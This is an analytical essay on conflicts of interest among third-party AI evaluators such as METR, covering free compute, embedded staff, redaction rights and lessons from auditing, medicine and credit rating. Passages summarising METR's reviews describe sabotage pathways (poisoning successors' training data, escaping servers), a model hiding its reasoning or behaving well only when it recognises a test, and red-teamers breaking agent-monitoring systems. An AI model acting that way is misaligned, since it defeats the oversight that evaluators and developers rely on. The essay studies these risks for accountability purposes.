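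METR does not give an amount for these tokens, so outsiders can't value them. Coefficient granted Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which shows that such costs can exceed the pay of an evaluator's best-paid employee. That figure can't be used to estimate METR's costs, because Epoch runs different tests and the grant may cover more than tokens. METR could help readers judge by publishing how many tokens it received from each company, what they would have cost at the normal price, and how it used them.

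A critic could say that free tokens are as good as cash. If METR's engineers would otherwise spend $200,000 a year on AI coding tools, free tools leave METR with $200,000 more for salaries. A cheque from the company for the same amount would make little difference, except that METR would then have to say that it accepts company funding.

The usual reply is that nobody can test a model without using it. If METR paid for access, its donors' money would go to some of the richest companies in the world. An unreleased model may have no price, because the company isn't selling it. Free tokens also give METR less security than cash of the same value, because it can't save them for a bad year or use them to pay rent.

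The reply is convincing for evaluations, but much less so for engineering. METR can't evaluate OpenAI's model without using it, so it depends on OpenAI for access whoever pays, and OpenAI could close a paid account too. But writing ordinary software doesn't require free tools from a company that METR evaluates. METR could buy them, as other organisations do, so the free tokens cover a normal business expense, much as a donation would.

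Research is harder to classify. A project comparing twenty models over several months may need access from many companies, and paying for all of that access could be too expensive for METR. If one company withdrew its free tokens, METR might have to drop that company's models or raise more money. A donor could solve this by paying METR's computing costs, as Coefficient did for Epoch, but this would shift some of METR's dependence from the companies to the donor.

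The number of free tokens a company provides can also affect test results directly. An AI agent may use many tokens on a long task, and often does better with more. If a company gave an evaluator too few, the company's model might look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was, even if the company censored nothing. Evaluators should therefore report whether they ran out of tokens or had to shorten their tests.

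Consumer Reports, a US magazine that tests products, buys them in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially prepared samples. METR could do something similar with released models by running part of each test through a normal paid account and comparing the results with those from its free access. This would cost far less than paying for all the model use in its tests, but it wouldn't work for unreleased models.

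Anthropic has also supplied METR's embedded team with equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six desks and laptops are worth very little compared with METR's budget, and Anthropic has a good security reason to keep confidential data on its own machines. Working there every day may matter more than the equipment, since it will make the evaluators better informed about Anthropic and probably friendlier with its staff.

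Gyges objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. That is largely true of the desks and tokens too. If Anthropic withdrew them after a critical report, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic, which has promised evaluators lasting access. A gradual change would be much harder to criticise. For example, Anthropic could be slow to approve a request for more tokens, and METR might never know whether its last report was the reason.

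### Fees and limits on company money

FAR.AI's consulting policy, on a page headed *We are committed to transparency*, lets it take money from for-profit AI developers but limits the total to 10% of its yearly revenue. The limit covers all developers combined and includes charities acting on their behalf, so a company can't avoid it by paying through its own foundation. FAR.AI also commits to disclosing what fraction of its revenue comes from this consulting.

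The table compares FAR.AI's rules with those of three other evaluators.

| Evaluator | What AI companies pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nothing for evaluations, but they provide free tokens | No funding from AI companies |
| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical | At most 10% of yearly revenue from for-profit developers |
| Epoch AI | At least what industry consultants charge | Prefers contracts that leave it in control of what it publishes |
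| Apollo Research | Generally a market fee | No fee that depends on the result |

FAR.AI and Epoch both say they charge companies enough to avoid subsidising them. This is a fair objection to METR's practice of testing for free. Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford to pay for their own safety testing, and METR's donors are covering a cost that the companies might otherwise have to pay. The donors may think this is a good bargain because METR has no fee to lose.

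Apollo's rule still leaves it hoping for repeat business. FAR.AI's limit deals with this problem better. If FAR.AI had revenue of $10 million and every developer stopped hiring it after a critical report, it would lose at most $1 million. It would have to make some cuts but could keep operating.

A limit based on one year's revenue can change sharply from year to year because donations to evaluators often arrive in large, irregular amounts. Under a 10% rule, Redwood could have earned up to $1 million from developers in 2023 but only about $2,200 in 2024, when its revenue collapsed, although it was doing similar work in both years. A limit based on average spending over several years would vary less. FAR.AI's rule also refers to revenue, which probably doesn't include free tokens, so an evaluator could stay well below 10% while relying heavily on a company's models.

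Paid work can also affect what an evaluator is free to publish. FAR.AI sometimes signs nondisclosure agreements, which often prevent it from commenting publicly on its tests of unreleased models. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish non-confidential findings, and it refuses any agreement that would stop it from speaking freely about released models. It will delay publishing a weakness that a company has not yet fixed, but not to protect the company from its competitors. Epoch's contract with OpenAI would not have met a similar standard, because it kept the sponsor's name secret for reasons unrelated to safety.

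## Whether published evaluations favour the companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best place to look for signs that an evaluator's ties have influenced its findings. METR lists five on its website, published between October 2025 and November 2026. In all five, METR agreed with Anthropic that the current risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Over the same period, METR became much more critical of the evidence Anthropic offered.

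### The first three reviews

In the October 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or escaping from the company's computers. METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's view of all nine.

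METR had more doubts about the reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their thoughts before they answer, and Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing about it, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts down. It might also recognise a safety test without mentioning it, and behave well only for the test. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

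Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. But METR could interview only one employee to check the company's other answers, and it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

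An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version contained three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but the public saw a milder review than the original report warranted. METR addressed this in its next two reviews by publishing two versions of each, one about the report as it first received it and another about Anthropic's revisions. It recommended that people read the first.

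In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

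The May review was harsher. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated research completely.

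METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's argument also relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

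### The reviews of October and November 2026

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that claim for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

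They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, because of some examples the company had left out of the public version.

METR's agreement in these four reviews was therefore a limited endorsement. It depended largely on what the models could not yet do, or on the fact that nothing terrible had happened. Both reasons weaken as models improve, and neither is much evidence that Anthropic can tell when the risk has risen.

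The November review dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that in August the company had publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

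In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought Anthropic had understated how much the models were accelerating research, and that they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

Anthropic had estimated how much AI sped up its research. METR's longer assessment, published the same day, instead compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that the rate had roughly doubled, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) noted that METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

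METR's criticism of the August wording is better evidence of its independence than the November finding, because the criticism suggested that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. The November finding contradicted what Anthropic had told the public, but the company did not seem to mind the headline estimate, and an evaluator risks little by publishing a finding that its subject already wants people to believe. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that the accelerating speed of progress was the reason its chief executive had called for AI companies to slow down (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

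### From a veto to redaction rights

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval. Its newer agreements mostly let a company remove confidential details but not block the report. The table shows the terms METR published for four pieces of work.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Its conclusions, but not Anthropic's answers to its checklist |
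| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw | Its conclusions, and any redactions it considered highly relevant to them |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the whole review or redact any part | That Anthropic had a veto and had redacted nothing |
| R&D review and assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

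The terms did not improve steadily. None of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had a right to approve it, but Anthropic had a full veto over the October review. The reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it. An evaluator who knows that Anthropic can block a review may soften a sentence before Anthropic sees it, and nobody outside would know. METR tried to limit this risk in October 2025 through an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of Anthropic's check. That was reassuring, but an informal understanding gives an evaluator little protection in a serious dispute.

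A right to redact is narrower, but it can still remove a great deal. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions. In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

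METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Readers could still see METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The published analysis also showed that other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

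METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was much harder to check, and so the most open to hidden bias. As Brinsa noted, outsiders could not see some of the evidence METR had used to weigh other explanations, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders could judge the evaluators. If readers can see the evidence and methods, a company cannot easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although Anthropic chose the redactions and METR was open about them.

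Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. On December 4, White refused, citing the commercial reasons Anthropic had given for the redactions. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11. His argument is persuasive about competition, because members of Parliament do not build AI models, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

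### Terms for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators see far more than METR's early reviewers did. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

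The bank comparison is too generous in one respect. Examiners have a legal right to be in the bank, so the bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR's team works at Anthropic by agreement.

OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay may be harmless if engineers need a few weeks to fix a security hole, but it matters much more if the finding would have come out just before a product launch or a sale of shares.

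The value of both agreements depends on details such as who decides whether a redaction is narrow or whether information is confidential. If the company decides, an evaluator who disagrees can only complain in public, and may not be able to explain the complaint. An agreement could instead send disputes to someone both sides trust, such as a retired judge with technical advisers. It could also set a maximum delay, after which the evaluator may publish even if the company objects.

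### Access as a source of dependence

METR depends more on the companies' permission than on any particular donor. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it cannot buy access to Anthropic's internal systems. Companies also give METR free tokens for its work. One reader commented on the *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

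The record so far gives some grounds for optimism. METR published its harsh review on May 8, 2026. On August 12 its staff began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. They held about fifteen interviews, whereas METR had managed only one employee interview by October 2025. Anthropic evidently did not punish METR for its criticism, and if anything gave it more access.

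This is only one case, and Anthropic had its own reasons to be generous. It was preparing to sell shares to the public while asking other companies to accept outside scrutiny. The evaluator in this case also kept its access. If a company quietly stopped inviting a smaller evaluator after a harsh draft, that evaluator would probably have no published report that revealed the change.

An evaluator may also hold back without any threat from the company. METR, for example, admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected some judgment calls in the *Frontier Risk Report*. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part, but a customer or regulator might most want to know which company was least safe.

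METR was unusually frank about its incentives. A less scrupulous evaluator would have the same incentives and not mention them, so it would be a mistake to trust METR less than evaluators that have disclosed none.

### What critical findings can rule out

METR's reviews are strong evidence against simple capture, in which an evaluator approves whatever the company says. Suppose a captured evaluator has a 10% chance of publishing reviews this critical, and an independent one has an 80% chance. A reader who initially thought METR was equally likely to be captured or independent would, after reading the reviews, put the probability of capture at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

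A milder bias is much harder to exclude. An evaluator that leans slightly towards the company's conclusions but criticises its methods freely might have a 70% chance of publishing the same reviews. A reader who initially thought the evaluator was equally likely to be mildly biased or independent would, after seeing the reviews, lower the probability of bias only from 50% to 47%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result, because a mildly biased evaluator also publishes criticism.

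METR's repeated agreement that risk was low is equally hard to interpret. An honest evaluator would have reached that conclusion if the risk was low, and so would one afraid to say otherwise. The absence of a catastrophe does not settle the matter, because a year without one would be by far the most likely outcome whether the annual risk was 0.1% or 1%.

The final report rarely shows whether its wording was softened. An evaluator may change "inadequate" to "could be stronger" after reasonable second thoughts or to avoid an awkward meeting. Readers would need the drafts and the comments that prompted each change to tell which. Even those would not show what the evaluator decided not to write at all.

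Topics that an evaluator avoided are even harder to find. METR based its November assessment on records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models. One ordinary explanation is that the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who were studying the speed of research rather than the models' behaviour. But the record would look the same if an evaluator had been reluctant to ask for too much.

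The biggest problem is missing reports, which may be the ones least favourable to the companies. Companies could leave the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise without public notice until they had approved the use of their non-public information. METR's home page names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not one of the four in that report. Amazon may well have taken part in a different project, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a company withdrawing after seeing an embarrassing draft.

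### Comparing METR with other evaluators

SaferAI is a useful comparison because it can rate a company's safety practices from published documents, without the company's permission. Its ratings are much like METR's reviews, since Anthropic ranks first but has a low and falling score.

SaferAI's ratings are compatible with METR's reviews of Anthropic. SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk, while METR judged how large Anthropic's risk was at the time. A company can manage risk badly and still be fairly safe for now because its models are not very capable, which is roughly what METR concluded about Anthropic. A harsher rating from SaferAI therefore does not show that fear of losing access made METR lenient. SaferAI also has its own ties to Anthropic, through its main funder and one of its advisers.

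Two exercises allow a closer comparison. In each, evaluators attacked the system a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system and had also found new vulnerabilities. These results show no obvious sign that METR went easier on Anthropic. But two people worked on OpenAI's system and one on Anthropic's, seven months apart, and nobody knows how many weaknesses each system had before testing.

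### How to test for bias

A better test would be to give the same evidence to reviewers with and without ties to a company and compare their judgments. Before anyone saw the evidence, the organisers would publicly register how they would define a tie, what they would ask the reviewers, and how they would analyse the results. Otherwise they could try several definitions of a tie and report only the one that produced an interesting difference.

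Each reviewer would read evidence from two companies, for example Anthropic and a second company to which neither group had ties. The second company is needed because people with friends at AI companies may be more relaxed about AI in general. Suppose the reviewers score each company's risk from 0 to 10, and their average scores are as follows.

| Reviewers | Anthropic's risk | Other company's risk | Difference |
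|---|---|---|---|
| With ties to Anthropic | 4.0 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Without ties | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |

The reviewers with ties scored Anthropic one point lower than the others did. But they also scored the other company half a point lower, so only the remaining half point could be leniency towards Anthropic in particular.

Even that half point could have an innocent explanation. A former Anthropic employee may understand the company's evidence better and have good reasons to worry less. The organisers could check for this by planting known mistakes in the material, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no". Inside knowledge should help a reviewer find the mistakes. If reviewers with ties found as many as other reviewers did but described them as less serious, or left them out of their final reports, leniency would be the more likely explanation.

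The test would need many reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of d points at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 16 × (s/d)² reviewers in each group, where s is the standard deviation of individual reviewers' differences. If s is 2 points, detecting a bias of 1 point takes 64 reviewers in each group. With 16 in each group, the test could reliably detect only a bias of 2 points or more. METR's entire staff would not fill one group of 64, and few people outside the companies have the right skills, so a first study could probably find only a large bias. The study should also use evidence from several pairs of companies or models, in case reviewers react unusually to one report.

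An experiment could randomly assign dependence on access, the tie that evaluators find hardest to give up, although it could not randomly assign friendships or old jobs. The organisers would tell half of the reviewers that the company would read their reports and choose whom to invite for the next, better-paid round, and tell the other half that an independent panel would choose. Both statements would have to be true. If the first group wrote gentler reports about the same evidence, the prospect of another invitation would be the likely cause, even if some reviewers already had friends at the company.

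A comparison of finished reports would still miss evaluations that were abandoned. To make these visible, evaluators could list each evaluation in a public register when it begins, with the company's name, the main questions and the expected publication date. If a company withdrew, the entry would remain with no report attached. Companies might be less willing to begin an evaluation on those terms, which would be a real drawback, though they would have abandoned some of the lost evaluations anyway.

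The companies would also have to share confidential evidence with many more people, and White's letter suggests that Anthropic would refuse to do this for its newest work. Older evidence might be easier to obtain. The material behind the October 2025 review concerns models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it has probably lost most of its commercial value. METR has already published its judgments of that material, and reviewers who had not read them could judge the material independently.

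Byrne's request offers a smaller opportunity to check METR's judgement. If Anthropic gave the committee the unredacted November assessment in confidence, the committee could ask a few specialists with no ties to Anthropic or METR to write down their own estimates of the acceleration and its causes. They would need to see the underlying evidence before METR's conclusions. The group would be too small to measure METR's bias, but if they all put AI's share of the acceleration at 30% instead of 80%, METR would need to explain the difference.

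## Evidence on conflicted judgment from auditing, medicine and credit rating

Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on whether conflicts of interest change AI evaluators' findings. Researchers have run such experiments on auditors and financial advisers, and have compared thousands of medical trials by funding source. Conflicts of interest often changed people's judgments in these studies, though the size of the effect varied widely. AI evaluation differs from the older professions in that it has few qualified people, much of its evidence is secret, companies decide who gets access, most of the money is donated, and often nobody knows the right answer.

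### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory, and a firm could lose its licence for filing false reports. But auditors often charged less than the required measurements cost, so some auditors probably skipped them.

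Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other group, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
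- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, at nearly twice the usual price.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings, unannounced, at some factories under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a false figure is less likely to attract attention. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

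| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, pooled pay and checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore did not come only from using more honest firms.

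The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argued that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings, for example, would do little good if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor.

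The old Gujarat system looks more like a developer hiring a consulting firm than like METR's work. METR charges no fees, so it has no conflict over fees that paying it from a pool would remove. But AI companies choose which evaluators get access, and random assignment would take that choice away.

The Gujarat result does not justify expecting an 80% improvement in AI evaluation. The Gujarat auditors were making up measurements, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything similar. Chimney readings are also easier to check, because a second engineer can return ten days later and measure the same pollutant. A second AI evaluation team could rerun a benchmark or try again to break a safeguard, but it could not remeasure the probability that a model has hidden goals.

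### Auditors' judgments in the laboratory

Auditors who invent readings presumably do so knowingly, but a conflict of interest can also affect people who are trying to be fair. This unintended bias is probably the greater danger for AI evaluators. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts have compromised them.

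*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

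The result was only moderately strong, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. However, the effect might be larger in ordinary work. The auditors in the study had no real client to lose, and they had good reason to be careful because the consent form mentioned auditor bias in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

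The same researchers then ran two experiments, each with 112 members of the public. In each group of four, two participants played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two each advised one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's true value. They earned a bonus if they came close to a neutral expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million.

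In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers gave $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. They knew they might be biased and had a financial reason to correct for it, yet corrected far too little.

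The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat fee, some a commission, and some the chance of more business from their client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. Getting to know the client, rather than never meeting them, made no significant difference in the other experiment. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The results therefore don't show that taking someone's side matters more than money or friendship.

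AI evaluators are not supposed to take the company's side, so the closest parallel is an evaluator who helps a company and then judges it. A few METR staff did something like this in 2025, when they commented on drafts of an Anthropic report that METR later reviewed. An embedded evaluator could also start to act like a helpful colleague after months of working with a company's risk team, even if donors pay their salary.

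*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes forbidding evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. It bases this rule on a 2002 US law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. The laboratory experiments support such a rule, because the advisers could not put their first role aside when they took on a second.

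### Company money in medical trials

Medical researchers have much more data on funding, because most published trials state who paid for them. In 2017 Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

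Studies sponsored by a product's maker were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

The sponsored studies scored no worse on standard quality checks and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. An AI evaluator could likewise run every test properly and still summarise the results too favourably, and a reader who checked only the test procedures would miss this.

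Sponsorship may not explain the whole difference. Companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to believe in, while public funders may take on more doubtful ones. To reduce this problem, other researchers have compared similar trials of the same kind of treatment.

Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, analyzed 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant overall effect of commercial funding on estimated treatment effects. When they separated research on funding alone from research on whether the funder could influence the trial, funding alone made no clear difference. But trials at high risk of the funder's influence exaggerated the benefits of treatment by about 12% on average, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%.

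An overlapping group of researchers is now working with a larger collection of 4,936 trials. Their only reported result so far is preliminary and based on about a fifth of those trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report that commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 10%. If the full analysis confirms this, funding may affect results even where nobody can identify direct interference.

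Some researchers doubt that funding bias is a general problem. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues for abandoning the idea of funding bias because industry money does not by itself show that a result is different or wrong. This is a fair warning about judging any single trial by its funding, but the argument rests on one case study, which cannot outweigh a pattern across thousands of trials.

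A drug company's control over publication may matter as much as its money. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* examined 82 company-funded trials. The results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and the publication rights, and in 63% of the others. The second group had only about 24 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the difference fits the finding that a funder's influence over a trial matters more than the funding itself.

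This evidence is more reason to worry about Anthropic's veto and redactions than about METR's free tokens. The tokens still matter somewhat. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing plans for medical trials, treats free drugs, equipment and services as indirect financial support.

An AI company's test of its own model is the closest match to a drug company's trial, and such tests make up about two-thirds of the evaluations in system cards. The medical studies are a poorer guide to METR or Epoch AI, because the researchers did not examine charities whose donors own shares in the company under study.

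### Credit ratings and future employers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on top ratings for securities built on risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed in value.

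The crisis alone does not prove that fees caused the bad ratings, because the agencies might have honestly misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite better evidence from two studies published in 2011. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades.

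Credit analysts may also favor companies that could hire them. In 2016 Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings.

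Other researchers have found that the hope of a better job can improve people's work. Elisabeth Kempf reported in 2020 that investment banks were more likely to hire rating analysts with accurate records. In 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues examined the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Most of their evidence suggested that lawyers pursue cases more aggressively to develop and show their skill, and they found only limited evidence that lawyers went easy on defendants to please future employers.

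These findings are compatible. A lawyer who leaves the SEC often joins a law firm, which wants someone who wins cases. An analyst who hopes to join a company she rates can help that company immediately by giving it a better rating. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company was in a position more like the analyst's. However, Anthropic may also want to hire people who are good at finding its mistakes.

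Hoping for a job at an AI company could therefore have mixed effects on an evaluator's work. An evaluator can impress the company by finding a real security hole, because its engineers can confirm that the hole exists. It is harder to impress anyone by disputing an estimate of catastrophic risk that nobody can check. The evaluator might then test the model thoroughly but judge its overall risk too leniently.

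None of these researchers could randomly assign people to future jobs, so an analyst who rated a company highly and later joined it may have done both because she admired it. The same could be true of an evaluator who moves to Anthropic, so a favourable report followed by a job there would not by itself show that the prospect of the job influenced the report.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

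*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is appealing because it costs little and nobody has to give up a grant, a friend or a job. But it can fail in two ways, according to *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005).

In one experiment, advisers who could look closely at a jar of coins advised people who had seen it only from a distance and had to guess its value. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. When the researchers disclosed this, the people guessing did not discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more. Once the other person had been warned, advisers could feel freer to mislead, and they had a reason to offset the discount they expected.

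An example with invented numbers shows how the two failures combine. Suppose the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $23 and the other person guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser says $27, and the other person becomes suspicious, subtracts $3 and guesses $24. The guess is now $4 too high instead of $2, even though the guesser trusts the adviser less.

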